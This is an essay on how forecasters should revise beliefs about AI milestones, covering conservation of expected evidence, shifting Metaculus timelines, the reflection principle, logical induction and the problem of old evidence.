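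People who wait for a predicted event may read too much into a run of years in which it doesn't happen. Scott Alexander's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* gives the example of a doctor who warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug might be unsafe, then says the same of 250 mg and 500 mg. Each dose does no harm, so the patient stops listening, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander suggests asking how likely the event was supposed to be each time. Suppose someone is evenly split between a theory on which disaster has a 2 per cent chance at each step and a theory on which it has no chance. After three safe steps, their credence in the first theory should fall only from 50 to 48.5 per cent. If the chance under the first theory were 90 per cent instead, their credence should fall to about 0.1 per cent.

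### Forecasts of a date

Many AI forecasts give an expected date, which can keep moving later even if the forecaster has made no mistake. Suppose someone rolls a 20-sided die until a 1 appears, which takes 20 rolls on average. The first roll has a 19 in 20 chance of failing, which would move the expected finish one roll later, to roll 21, because another 20 rolls would be expected from that point. It has a 1 in 20 chance of succeeding, which would bring the finish 19 rolls earlier than expected. The average change is therefore zero. Before every roll, the roller can be 95 per cent sure that the expected finish will move later, but has no reason to change the estimate in advance.

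The median is the roll by which a 1 is at least as likely as not to have appeared, and it behaves differently.

| | Before the first roll | After a failure (95%) | After a success (5%) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean finishing roll | 20 | 21 | 1 | 0 |
| Median finishing roll | 14 | 15 | 1 | 0.3 later |
| Probability of a 1 by roll 20 | 64.2% | 62.3% | 100% | 0 |

A success moves the median only 13 rolls earlier, which is too little to offset the likely delay. The roller should therefore expect the median to move later even on average, although their beliefs are consistent. The theorem applies to probabilities and to the means calculated from them, but not to medians.

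A forecaster can also expect her median to move earlier. Suppose she gives a 60 per cent chance that some advanced AI system will arrive in 2050 and a 40 per cent chance that it will arrive in 2030, and will find out next year which is right. Her median today is 2050. Next year it will be either 2050 or 2030, with a probability-weighted average of 2042. She should therefore expect her median to move eight years earlier on average, but she should expect no average change in her mean, which is already 2042. Since AI forecasters usually publish medians, a predictable shift in a published date does not by itself show that a forecaster is irrational.

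A rational forecast of whether something will happen by a fixed deadline can fall steadily as time passes without it happening. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* quotes Scott Alexander, who was puzzled by a wartime forecast that fell almost every day. If a stock did that for twenty days, he wrote, investors would notice and bet against it. A commenter replied with the example of a market on whether a ten-sided die, rolled once a day, will show a 0 within ten days. The right price starts at about 65 per cent. If no 0 appears, it falls to 61, 57, 52 and eventually zero, and there is a 35 per cent chance that it falls all the way without interruption. Nobody can profit on average by betting on the fall, because a 0 on any day would send the price to 100.

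Another comment gives the example of a takeover bid, which resembles a likely milestone. A company's shares trade at $100 when a buyer offers $200. They might jump to $170 at once, because a sale is now likely, and then climb slowly to $200 by the day of the sale, as the risk of the deal falling through shrinks. If the deal did fall through, the price would return to about $100.

Alexander also suggested a more mundane explanation, that a site's forecast combines many people's predictions, some of which are out of date. If most people earlier predicted 80 per cent and newcomers predict 10, the combined forecast will fall for days as more people arrive. Metaculus has a method for limiting this effect, but Alexander doubted that it removed the problem entirely. This kind of drift is predictable on average, even if no individual forecaster is changing their mind too slowly.

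### The dispute over shrinking AI timelines

In April 2022, the Metaculus forecast for advanced AI moved to a date about five years earlier. Yudkowsky, whose own view had not changed in response to the evidence, wrote that being a slightly better Bayesian (someone who revises beliefs by the rules of probability) meant a lifetime of watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions". He implied that he had made the same update six years before them and that a sane person's beliefs would now move at random. He asked whether Metaculus would give a saner answer if asked to predict its own forecast three years later. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (Jotto999, 2022) quotes these remarks and objects that Yudkowsky was mocking others without having any scored forecasts of his own.

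It can be rational to expect that your belief will probably move in a known direction. The theorem doesn't require equal chances of equal steps up and down, and many lopsided patterns also satisfy it. Suppose someone gives a president a 60 per cent chance of re-election. There might be two chances in three that next month's news will raise this to 63 per cent and one in three that it will lower it to 54, which still averages 60. If the president is heading for victory, these forecasts will probably climb fairly steadily.

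Hart and Rinott's result gives another reason for caution. Carroll can predict the direction of Alice's beliefs because he knows something that she doesn't, and she may be reasoning perfectly well from what she has. Hart and Rinott show that he can do this without being certain of H. If he starts with a higher credence in H than Alice and otherwise shares her view of how the evidence bears on it, he will expect her credence to move towards his. Anyone who expects advanced AI sooner than Metaculus forecasts should therefore expect the forecast to move earlier, even if they are wrong about AI and the forecasters are reasoning well. To show that the forecasters made an error, they have to show that the forecasters could have predicted the change from their own evidence.

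The 2022 case was mixed on that narrower question. Another jump followed in May, when DeepMind released Gato, a single system that could handle both language and games. Daniel Kokotajlo, who also publishes AI forecasts, thought Yudkowsky was right to complain, because Gato only combined components that others had already published. But David Johnston, one of the Metaculus forecasters, explained in the same discussion that he had never much doubted the technology, but had doubted that anyone would bother to combine those abilities in one system, as the question required. Gato removed that doubt, and he moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026.

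Yudkowsky claimed the May jump as a successful prediction, because his April remark implied that the Metaculus forecast would shift again within three years. Another commenter, artifex, replied that most Metaculus forecasters would also have predicted another shift, because the median was so volatile. He later reported that the date for general AI had moved from June 2036 to July 2043 between July and September 2022, and then back to March 2038. A forecast that moves seven years later and then five years earlier is not following a predictable path, though the forecasters may be overreacting to news.

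The longer record also contains a reversal. The Decoder reported that Metaculus's forecast date for a weak form of general AI had moved to January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the date forecast in early 2020. By July 2026, the forecast date had moved later, to September 2027. Someone who had extended the earlier trend would have predicted too early a date. Part of the reversal was due to the passing of time, as with the die, because January 2026 had already passed.

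*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* discusses the advice that people whose worry about AI keeps growing should jump to the end of the trend. Its example is a person who expects either a catastrophe from AI or, at some unknown time, a solution to the problem of making AI safe. Suppose, for illustration, that this person gives catastrophe a 40 per cent chance and a solution this year a 10 per cent chance. If no solution appears, their credence in catastrophe should rise to about 44 per cent, and if one does, it should fall to zero. The rise is nine times as likely as the fall, but they would be wrong to raise their credence in advance. The essay accepts that someone should update all the way if they had been relying on one specific obstacle to dangerous AI and that obstacle turns out not to exist.

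This defence works only for people who would have lowered their credence after good news. A commenter on the essay doubted that many people with steadily rising worry consider AI safety research when they revise their estimates. If they don't, the rises aren't balanced by any chance of a fall, and the complaint against them is fair.

Another comment gives a reason why jumping ahead could make matters worse. Suppose a person becomes a little more convinced of something each time another acquaintance announces that they now believe it. If the acquaintances all rely on the same piece of evidence, the person is counting it repeatedly and has already become too confident. A steady trend in someone's beliefs therefore doesn't show whether they should continue in the same direction or move back.

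### What pattern would show an error?

An average change that stays well away from zero over many separate questions is the sign of an error in the forecasts. Counting how many forecasts rose is not enough. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated events an 80 per cent chance. If the forecasts are good, about 80 will rise to 100 per cent and about 20 will fall to zero. Rises outnumber falls by four to one, but the average change is about zero because 80 gains of 20 points cancel 20 losses of 80 points. If 95 of the events happen, the average change is 15 points upward and the forecasts were too low.

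For the same reason, whether the crowd moves towards a forecaster's view is a poor test of the forecaster's skill. Suppose ten events each have a 90 per cent chance of happening, and the crowd gives each one 90 per cent while a rival gives each one 99. Typically, nine of the events will happen, and each time the crowd will move towards the rival. But the rival is the worse forecaster, with an average squared error (a standard measure on which lower is better) of 0.098, compared with 0.09 for the crowd.

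A single series of forecasts is weak evidence either way. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", brought forward the expected date for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported slightly shorter timelines again. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) said that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had previously given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

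Three moves in the same direction would happen by chance one time in four if each were equally likely to go either way, so the run alone proves little. The reasons behind the moves are more informative. The November change came after METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. Lifland and colleagues called the share of this due to AI "very unexpected", and unexpected evidence should produce a large change. One reason given in April, that new models had continued the fast trend of the previous two years, is less convincing. It could justify shorter timelines for someone who had seen a substantial chance of a slowdown, but anyone who had been confident that the trend would last should already have expected it.

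Evidence from many forecasters seems stronger. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters (people with the best records on geopolitical questions), AI experts and the public had all expected slower progress. But these errors were not independent. If AI progress sped up for reasons that nobody could have known, every forecast that depended on its speed would be wrong in the same direction, and a hundred such forecasts would provide little more evidence than one. If the same groups underestimate progress again over the next 18 months, after seeing how far off they were, bad luck will be a much less plausible explanation.

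## Should you defer to what you expect to believe later?

Forecasters who keep shortening their AI timelines may have expected too little beforehand, or they may be overreacting to each new result. Similarly, someone who says "If an AI proved that conjecture, I'd be terrified" may be judging now what a proof would show, or predicting how they would feel. The argument for updating in advance often relies on the prediction, but conservation of expected evidence applies only to the judgement.

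A conditional credence sets the price a person would pay for a bet that is cancelled if the condition fails. The statisticians Troffaes and Goldstein point out that the usual mathematics of probability doesn't require this price to match what the person will think later. They might, for instance, think harder about information they already had. Suppose a sceptic's conditional credence in a progress hypothesis, given a proof, is 0.3, but they expect their credence after a proof to average 0.5 across all the ways it might come about. Then either the 0.3 is too low or the 0.5 would be an overreaction.

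### The reflection principle

In "Belief and the Will" (1984), the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule that sides with the later judgement. He called it reflection. Let L be the credence in H that a person will hold at some later time. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, states the rule as follows, for any number r:

P(H | L = r) = r

A person who supposes that they will give H a credence of 0.5 next year must, under that supposition, give it 0.5 now. They treat their future self as an expert. Averaging the possible values r of L, weighted by their probabilities, shows that P(H) must equal the expected value of L. This resembles conservation of expected evidence, except that the supposition is now about the person's own state of mind instead of the milestone.

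The statistician Michael Goldstein had argued more generally in 1983 that a person's estimate today must equal the estimate they expect, on average, to make later. *In Defense of Reflection* (Huttegger, 2013) explains that this argument covers estimates of any quantity, which would include the number of years until AI does most AI research.

Van Fraassen (1995) defended a weaker version without relying on bets. It requires only that a person's credence today lie within the range of credences they may come to hold. This version is too weak to support the argument about milestones. A sceptic at 0.2 who expects to be at 0.5 after a proof and 0.15 after a missed deadline satisfies it, whatever probability they give to the proof. A person violates it only if they expect to become more convinced whatever happens, or less convinced whatever happens.

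The original case for reflection was a betting argument, and the bookmaker who profited from the jump after GPT-6 used a version of it. Suppose a person gives probability d to later having credence r in H, and gives H probability n on the supposition that they will have that credence. Briggs shows that a bookmaker who trades at the person's prices can make a certain profit of d times the difference between r and n on every $1 ticket. With the GPT-6 figures, that is 0.8 × 0.3, or 24 cents. The profit disappears only if n equals r, as reflection requires.

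### Drugs and dinners

Briggs sorts the counterexamples to reflection into six kinds. In one counterexample, from the philosopher David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 per cent confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. Under reflection, someone certain they are about to take LSQ should already be that confident, but taking a drug is no evidence that people can fly.

In William Talbott's counterexample, which involves only ordinary forgetting, a man is eating spaghetti for dinner. He knows that he will eventually forget this meal and remember only that he eats spaghetti one night in ten, so his later credence that he had spaghetti tonight will be 0.1. Reflection would require him to have a credence of 0.1 now, while he is eating the spaghetti.

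The bookmaker can still make money from both of them by buying a ticket on human flight for almost nothing before the drug takes effect and selling it back for 99 cents afterwards. But the drug causes this loss, and the sober person's view of human flight is sensible. Briggs therefore distinguishes incoherence, such as believing both a claim and its opposite, from suspecting that you hold such beliefs or will hold them, which is only self-doubt and may be justified. On Briggs's account, the betting argument for reflection exposes self-doubt.

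Huttegger reaches a similar conclusion. On this account, the bets show that a person's present credences and expected future credences do not fit together, but not which to change. Ulysses knew that the Sirens' song would derange him, so he had no reason to adjust his beliefs to match the ones he would have while listening. But he could not reject those later beliefs and also consider them rational.

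Other philosophers doubt that the betting argument works even as a diagnosis. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) argues that it relies on dubious assumptions of infallibility. Without these, people who violate reflection face no certain loss if their credences obey the laws of probability and they respond to new evidence by adopting their earlier credences conditional on that evidence. In *Reflection, Introspection, and Book*, Zollman and Dorst (2024) find that the argument depends largely on whether people know their own credences and reliably act on them. They conclude that violating reflection isn't automatically irrational, because it matters how and why a person does so.

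### What counts as learning

According to the book chapter *Reflection* (2017), the drug and the forgotten dinner both involve a change of belief caused by something other than learning. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, likewise takes van Fraassen's original rule to be about learning, or about favourable changes of belief in general. Most repairs to the principle explicitly restrict it to such changes.

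Briggs's version requires deference only from a person who is certain that whatever they come to accept as evidence will be true, and that they will respond by adopting the credence they now hold conditional on that evidence. The second condition excludes forgetting as well as bad judgement, because a person who has lost information will not respond as their present credences require. Given some idealising assumptions, Briggs proves that when both conditions hold, the reflection principle follows from the ordinary laws of probability.

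Hardly anyone is certain of all this, so Briggs adds a version for everyone else:

P(H | L = r) = r − D(r)

D(r) is the amount by which the person expects a later credence of r to exceed what their evidence will support. It is negative if they expect to be too cautious. Briggs illustrates it with Patrick Maher's example of a magician named Persi, who is about to report the result of a coin toss. You are 90 per cent sure that he will know the result, and otherwise he will guess. You also know that you will be certain of whatever he reports. If he says heads, there is a 95 per cent chance that he is right, so your later credence of 1 will be 0.05 too high. Your credence in heads now, supposing that you will become certain of it, should therefore be 0.95.

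A person can have a D of zero and still expect to make mistakes. If they think they are equally likely to overrate and underrate the evidence, and by the same amount, the expected errors cancel out and they should defer in full. But D may depend on r. Briggs notes that complete certainty about a hard-to-verify scientific hypothesis is more likely to come from error than a credence of 0.45 is. Similarly, someone who imagines leaving a demonstration of a new AI system 99 per cent sure of catastrophe should discount that reaction more than if they imagine leaving 30 per cent sure.

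In another of Briggs's examples, an agnostic is considering a doctorate at a university whose professors all think it legitimate to choose one's beliefs, and expects to come out 90 per cent confident that God exists. If the university would teach them to recognise evidence they had been missing, they should defer to that later belief. If it would lower their standards, they should not, and if it would do some of each, they should defer in part. A sceptic who is considering a job at an AI laboratory, and expects to share their colleagues' views within a year, likewise has to judge how much of the change would come from recognising evidence and how much from lower standards.

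Briggs also considers a scientist who thinks she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking discovery, but knows that most scientists in her position justifiably come to doubt their discoveries within three months. Briggs accepts that if the scientist expects the contrary evidence to be accurate and not misleading, she should doubt her hypothesis now, although many people would resist doing so before the evidence arrives. An AI sceptic is in the same position if sceptical colleagues keep changing their minds after a few months of working with AI agents, for reasons the sceptic considers good.

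Huttegger gives a further argument for deference that does not rely on a bookmaker. Suppose a person thinks that only 70 per cent of the claims their later self gives a credence of 0.9 will be true. By their own estimate, their later self's average squared error on these claims will be 0.25, and a credence of 0.7 would reduce it to 0.21. So they expect their later self to miss an improvement. If they expect their later self to make every such improvement, they have to defer.

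A more practical test is whether a change in belief can be expected to lead to worse decisions. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967 that, on standard assumptions, a person should never expect to decide worse after receiving free information. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, extends this result to cases where a person knows nothing about how their beliefs will change, except that those beliefs satisfy a form of the reflection principle. He uses that principle as the criterion for whether a person regards the coming change as a learning experience. His example of a change that fails it is a captor putting a worm into a prisoner's brain that will make the prisoner believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. *Learning experiences and the value of knowledge* (2014) argues in the other direction, deriving the martingale property from the requirement that learning should not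 foreseeably lead to harmful decisions.

### Three ways to misjudge a milestone

Suppose Carlsmith's nervous flyer, while still on the ground, puts the chance of a crash at one in ten million, but knows they will put it at one in a hundred once on board. Boarding teaches them nothing about the aircraft, since they would board whether the plane was safe or faulty. Nearly all of the one in a hundred is therefore D, and they should not change today's estimate. Good's theorem suggests that the flyer could notice this by considering a button that forces an emergency landing, which they would refuse to give their later self.

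Most people would answer differently about a mathematical milestone. If a student is deciding whether to train as a mathematician and could find out for free whether an AI will prove a famous conjecture next year, they would probably want to know before deciding. This suggests that they consider the proof informative. Their preference doesn't rule out a moderate overreaction, because information may be worth having even if you expect to make slightly too much of it.

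Milestones also differ in how easily they mislead. A computer-checked proof leaves little doubt about what the AI achieved, although people may still disagree about its significance. A company's product demonstration is closer to Persi, since a skilled presenter can make a lucky success look like a reliable ability. Someone who expects such a demonstration to convince them should defer to that later belief only after discounting it for the chance that the demonstration will be misleading.

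People can also respond well when a good result arrives but badly when it doesn't. Zollman and Dorst describe a person who will become certain of heads if a coin lands heads, but will keep a credence of 0.5 if it lands tails. Her expected later credence in heads is 0.75, although the coin is fair. A sceptic who would react to a proof but not notice a missed deadline makes the same mistake. Deferring to that later self would mean believing today what one would believe after a success, so it is better to plan to respond to the missed deadline.

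Forgetting can distort a later judgement in either direction. By the time an AI proves a conjecture, someone who once knew exactly why experts thought it was out of reach may remember only that mathematicians found it hard, and so underrate the achievement. Or they may have forgotten why they thought success in mathematics would not carry over to other work, and so overrate it.

### Believing and realising

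Carlsmith expects his later self to have more data, but he also prefers a close view because people can believe something without it feeling real to them. Young men who went to war in high spirits might have agreed beforehand that the trenches would be unpleasant and that some of their friends would die, but part of them did not expect it. Everyone knows that they will die, yet a patient who sees a scan and hears a doctor's estimate in months learns it afresh. Carlsmith thinks people can likewise use the word "superintelligence" correctly for years without taking in what it would mean.

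He compares a journalist who has the accurate casualty count with a soldier on the ground, whom he trusts to know what a casualty means. The comparison supports a narrower conclusion than he needs. The soldier understands better how bad the war is, but a soldier under fire is poorly placed to estimate how many of the army will survive. A credence is more like the journalist's count than the soldier's understanding. Whether AI will do most AI research by 2030 is mainly a question about rates of progress, and a person can estimate those without being moved by them.

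The close view matters more for estimates of catastrophe. A person who has never pictured a system that is much better than humans at strategy and persuasion may underestimate the danger because they have overlooked what it could do. The close view changes their estimate by showing them what they missed. Carlsmith had second thoughts about his 5 per cent estimate for this kind of reason.

A strong reaction to a predicted event shows only that a person's feelings did not match their stated beliefs. In April 2023, Carlsmith opened a paper describing 25 AI agents that lived in a small simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. He felt more inclined to think that we live in a simulation. But a year earlier he would have given a very high probability to seeing something like this, and a friend had told him so. He asked himself whether the paper differed in any important way from older computer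 games, apart from being cute and human-like, and decided that his gut reaction was mistaken. If he was reacting to the cuteness, believing more strongly a year earlier that we live in a simulation would have been the wrong way to make his beliefs and feelings match.

Carlsmith also warns against becoming much more confident that AI systems are sentient once they appear on screen as charismatic people, and advises readers to predict this change and update now. But if companies will give their systems attractive faces whether or not the systems are sentient, the faces have a likelihood ratio of about 1, so they are almost no evidence of sentience. The right way to prepare is to resolve not to react to them, and readers need not change their credence today.

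People may also react too little when a milestone arrives. Carlsmith suggests that people may imagine frightening AI in a less ordinary world than the one in which it arrives. When an AI wins a mathematics olympiad, the person is still in the same flat with the same back pain, so it seems that this can't be the event they feared. People also get used to things quickly. Familiar surroundings are no better evidence that an AI is safe than an attractive face is evidence that it is sentient, so the calm they produce doesn't deserve deference either.

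But Carlsmith does not think he can dismiss every calm reaction in this way. If he would count his later alarm as a reason for alarm now, he has to count his later calm as a reason for calm, and he quotes the maxim "Yes requires the possibility of no." Suppose a person expects that, if they meet some advanced system, there is a 60 per cent chance they will raise their probability of catastrophe to 0.5, and a 40 per cent chance they will find the system less frightening than expected and lower it to 0.1. If they trust both reactions, their present probability of catastrophe, given that they meet such a system, should be 0.34. If they trust only the alarm, and replace the 0.1 with their present 0.3, they get 0.42, and the extra 0.08 comes entirely from ignoring the reassuring reaction.

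There is still a good case for judging in advance. Before a milestone happens, a person can ask how probable it would be if the progress hypothesis were false, which is harder to answer fairly once everyone is talking about it. They can also consider several milestones together and notice that they expect to be astonished by each one. An early judgement also gives them something to compare their later one with. The flyer can make this comparison because they have been sure of a crash on many flights and have landed safely every time. People who follow AI can check some of their past reactions against what happened next, as can those who once expected more to follow from computer chess. No comparable record exists for catastrophe, so nobody has been able to check how reliable a person's fear of it is.

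However, people should not treat an early judgement as binding. Carlsmith advises them to learn what they can from their earlier selves but "to learn harder from the actual world". Someone who wrote down an estimate of 0.4 before the milestone and believes 0.7 when it arrives should ask what they have learned since. The 0.7 may well be right if they can name something specific, such as the method behind a proof or an ability the system turned out to have, but the 0.4 is the better guide if they can point only to how it felt to watch.

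A sceptic can therefore reject the argument's third premise, that the credence they would hold after the milestone would be reasonable. But distrust has to be very strong before it makes much difference. The sceptic who gives a proof a 60 per cent chance expects to have a credence of 0.5 if it happens and 0.15 if it doesn't. If they think excitement would account for 0.1 of the 0.5, their credence today should be 0.30 instead of 0.36. That is still well above the 0.2 they report. To defend the 0.2 by distrust alone, they would have to believe that the proof would justify a credence of only about 0.23, and that almost nine-tenths of their rise from 0.2 to 0.5 would be a mistake.

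## Does the argument bind people who cannot work out all their probabilities?

Conservation of expected evidence describes a person who has a credence in every claim and sees everything that follows from those credences, but no real person does this. A sceptic may never have assigned a probability to the claim that AI will do most AI research by 2030, or compared that claim with their views on mathematical milestones. They can object that a rule for perfect reasoners doesn't apply to them.

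The objection holds for the speaker in Carlsmith's dialogue who changed her estimate of the probability of a potato becoming president by a factor of ten billion. Carlsmith thinks it is a mistake to picture her as revising a complete set of probabilities, with an entry for every thought she might have next. None of her decisions could depend on the difference between the two estimates, so she would gain nothing by working out which one fits her other beliefs.

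Carlsmith does not extend this excuse to AI catastrophe, where he thinks even rough probabilities are worth debating. A move from one in five million to one in a hundred is a much smaller jump as a ratio, but it could decide whether a government spends money on prevention. But he warns that people have poor intuitions about extreme numbers. So when somebody gives a tiny probability, it is worth asking whether they have reasons for it, as Thorstad did, or just picked a number that sounded small enough.

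### Holding part of the evidence in mind

Carlsmith's worry about AI varies from day to day. On some days he cannot see how things could go well, and on others the argument for catastrophe seems oddly specific to him. Katja Grace suggested to him that people can hold only some of their evidence in mind at once, and that different parts come to mind at different times.

Suppose a sceptic says 0.4 on days when they think about how fast AI has improved, and 0.1 on days when they think about everything it still does badly. If each number were a full credence, the swings would be a serious fault, because the sceptic learns nothing between those days. On Grace's model, each number reflects only part of what they know. They can do better by writing down both sets of reasons and judging them together. The result need not be the average, 0.25, since some weaknesses may seem less important given the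 rate of improvement.

The model also suggests why a milestone might change people's beliefs more than they predicted. When an AI proves a famous conjecture, the news brings to mind every reason for expecting rapid progress, including reasons the sceptic has had for years. The sceptic could have considered those reasons earlier, so the part of the change that comes from them supports updating in advance. But the news may also make the sceptic overlook the opposing reasons, and they should discount any part of the change that comes from that.

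People also lose track of evidence as it builds up, which Carlsmith mentions as a further complication. Someone may find that their worry has grown a lot in two years even though AI has improved only as fast as they expected. They might conclude that they have reasoned badly, when they have also been responding to something else, such as more people coming to share the worry.

### Learning by thinking

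The sceptic who multiplied out their own estimates and moved from 0.2 to 0.36 changed their mind without observing anything. Standard probability theory cannot describe this change, because it assumes a reasoner who would never have started at 0.2. The argument for updating in advance therefore needs an account of how people should revise their beliefs by thinking.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) offers a standard for beliefs about mathematics and computation. Suppose a person knows what program a computer is running but not what it will output. If the output depends on the 87,653rd digit of pi, they could work it out by thought alone, which they couldn't do if it depended on a coin toss they didn't see. Probability theory handles the coin well but doesn't allow uncertainty about the digit. If the digit is a 7, that fact follows from the rest of arithmetic,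 so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of it as they are that 1 + 1 = 2. Likewise, if the Riemann hypothesis can be proved, a perfect reasoner would already be certain of it, even though no one has proved it yet.

The usual betting test is just as strict, since a bookmaker can profit from anyone who doesn't know a mathematical fact that the bookmaker knows. Garrabrant and colleagues relax the test. They treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market where a share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Traders may use any strategy that a computer can work out reasonably quickly. A reasoner passes if no such trader can make unlimited profits over time while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a reasoner a logical inductor and prove that a computer program can be one.

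A logical inductor's beliefs come to satisfy a version of the martingale property:

P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) ≈ E<sub>n</sub>[P<sub>f(n)</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>)]

Here φ<sub>n</sub> is the nth in a series of statements, P<sub>n</sub> is the reasoner's probability on day n, E<sub>n</sub> is their expectation on that day, and f(n) is some later day. The gap between the two sides shrinks towards zero as n grows. So the reasoner learns not to expect further thought to raise or lower their probabilities on average.

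A reasoner's probability can equal their expected later probability even if they don't trust their later estimates. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes a reasoner who gives a statement a probability of 0.5 and is sure that they will later work out the answer and believe the opposite. Their expected later probability is still 0.5. A separate theorem rules this out for logical inductors. Roughly, if a logical inductor supposes that it will later give a statement more than 95 per cent, it gives the statement at least 95 per cent under that supposition. This is close to the reflection principle, but it needs a small allowance for imprecision because of statements such as "tomorrow at 10 am you will give this claim a probability below 80 per cent", which is false if the later probability is 80 per cent or more.

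The 2017 paper also compares a logical inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received a stream of unproved results from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy would have good reason to believe the next one before anyone had proved it. In much the same way, people can learn from a run of AI successes to expect the next one before it happens.

However, these theorems give limited support to the argument about milestones. They concern mathematical statements, whereas the date at which AI will do most AI research also depends on money, computing power and people's choices. They describe what happens eventually but guarantee little about how soon, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". They also allow any finite number of mistakes, so one predictable jump after GPT-6 would not violate their standard. A person would violate it if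 their probability kept rising after each success without falling enough after disappointments, because a trader could keep buying before the news and selling after it.

### Evidence that is already known

In 1915, Albert Einstein showed that his general theory of relativity explained a peculiarity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. This rightly made him more confident in the theory. But the fact about Mercury, M, was already known, so P(M) was already 1. That makes P(T|M) equal to P(T), where T is the theory, so conditioning on M should not have raised his confidence. The philosopher Clark Glymour raised this problem of old evidence in 1980.

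Foreseeable milestones produce a mild form of the problem of old evidence. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that AI will produce a certain proof can become at most one percentage point more confident in any hypothesis on seeing it. They may still be right that the proof is strong evidence, because it would greatly move someone who had not expected it. The first person's credence is already high because they expected the proof.

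They would be making a mistake if they then counted the proof a second time. The sceptic who was at 0.2 thought that a proof would take them to 0.5, which requires a likelihood ratio of 4. If they correct their credence to 0.36 in advance and then apply the same ratio when the proof arrives, they will end up at 0.69. The ratio that fits their corrected beliefs is 1.8, which takes them to 0.5 as planned.

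Garber's well-known 1983 reply to Glymour is that Einstein did learn something in 1915, namely the logical fact that his theory implied M. On this view, people can also keep learning from a milestone after it has happened. Someone who has known about the Riemann proof for a month may only then notice that much of AI research also has clear tests of success, and may reasonably raise their credence that AI will take over that research.

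Philosophers still dispute this reply. *Bayesian Epistemology*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports the worry that working out an implication only clarifies evidence a person already has. It also cites van Fraassen's argument that the reply contradicts itself, because it uses rules that require certainty about logic to describe someone who is uncertain about it. Sprenger and Hartmann, quoted in *The Problem of Old Evidence*, call the problem "one of the most troubling and persistent challenges" for this theory of evidence. By contrast, Jefferys says in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data* that Glymour made an elementary error.

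A common solution, according to *Problem of Old Evidence*, is to pretend that every hypothesis was available from the start and judge each one on all the evidence. For a milestone, this means asking how probable it would have seemed to someone who did not know it had happened. That is hard to do honestly because nobody can unlearn the news. A commenter on *Problem of Old Evidence, the Paradox of Ignorance and Shapley Values* suggests training a language model only on texts from before an event, then asking it for a forecast. Another commenter doubts that anyone could keep all hints of the outcome out of such an experiment.

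The same essay discusses a puzzle from the AI researcher Paul Christiano about two reasoners judging whether a rule holds for every number. The weaker one checks the first few cases, is surprised each time that the rule holds, and grows more confident in it. The stronger one could work those cases out in advance, so it learns nothing from them. If both started with the same credence in the rule, the stronger one now has the lower credence, even though it knew more. A commenter points out that they could have started with the same credence only if the stronger one treated the early cases as weaker evidence for the rule than the other did. The same applies if one person always expected AI to prove great theorems, another never did, and both have equally low credence in automated AI research. The first person must think the theorems are weaker evidence for automated AI research than the second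 does. They may have a good reason to think so, but having expected the theorems is not enough of a reason by itself.

### A route nobody had considered

A conditional credence covers only the possibilities that a person has thought of, and OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis defied expectations. The Riemann hypothesis places certain zeros at exactly one half on a scale from 0 to 1, while the quasi-Riemann hypothesis requires only that they all stay below some fixed point short of 1. *The Waring-Goldbach problem in short intervals under the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that OpenAI's proof put that point at 7/8. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long thought that a proof would need new concepts, but this one needed none. The mathematician Alexander Dunn called it "a surprising synthesis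 of well-known ideas".

The proof of the full Riemann hypothesis in November appeared only as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the proof the next day, but that people could hardly read it. Someone who said in 2024 what they would conclude from an AI proof was probably imagining a paper that mathematicians could study.

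Such a person has no earlier judgement to apply. *Bayesian Epistemology* discusses a similar case, in which a physics student's first lesson about relativity is that it explains Mercury's orbit. She becomes less confident in Newton's theory, but before the lesson she had no credence in relativity or in its explaining the orbit. Some philosophers respond by weakening the rule for learning. Under the weaker rule, a person who has a plan for responding to some evidence should plan to adopt their credence conditional on that evidence, but they need not have a plan for all possible evidence.

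Another response is to keep the ratios between the possibilities the person had already considered. Suppose someone has two explanations of how an AI might prove a hard theorem, general reasoning ability and brute search, and thinks the second is twice as likely. Assuming one of the two is right, they give general reasoning a credence of one third. Then they think of a third explanation, that the AI connects known results which no single mathematician has read together. If they find this as likely as general reasoning, the ratios become 1 to 2 to 1, and their credence in general reasoning falls to a quarter even though they have no new evidence against it.

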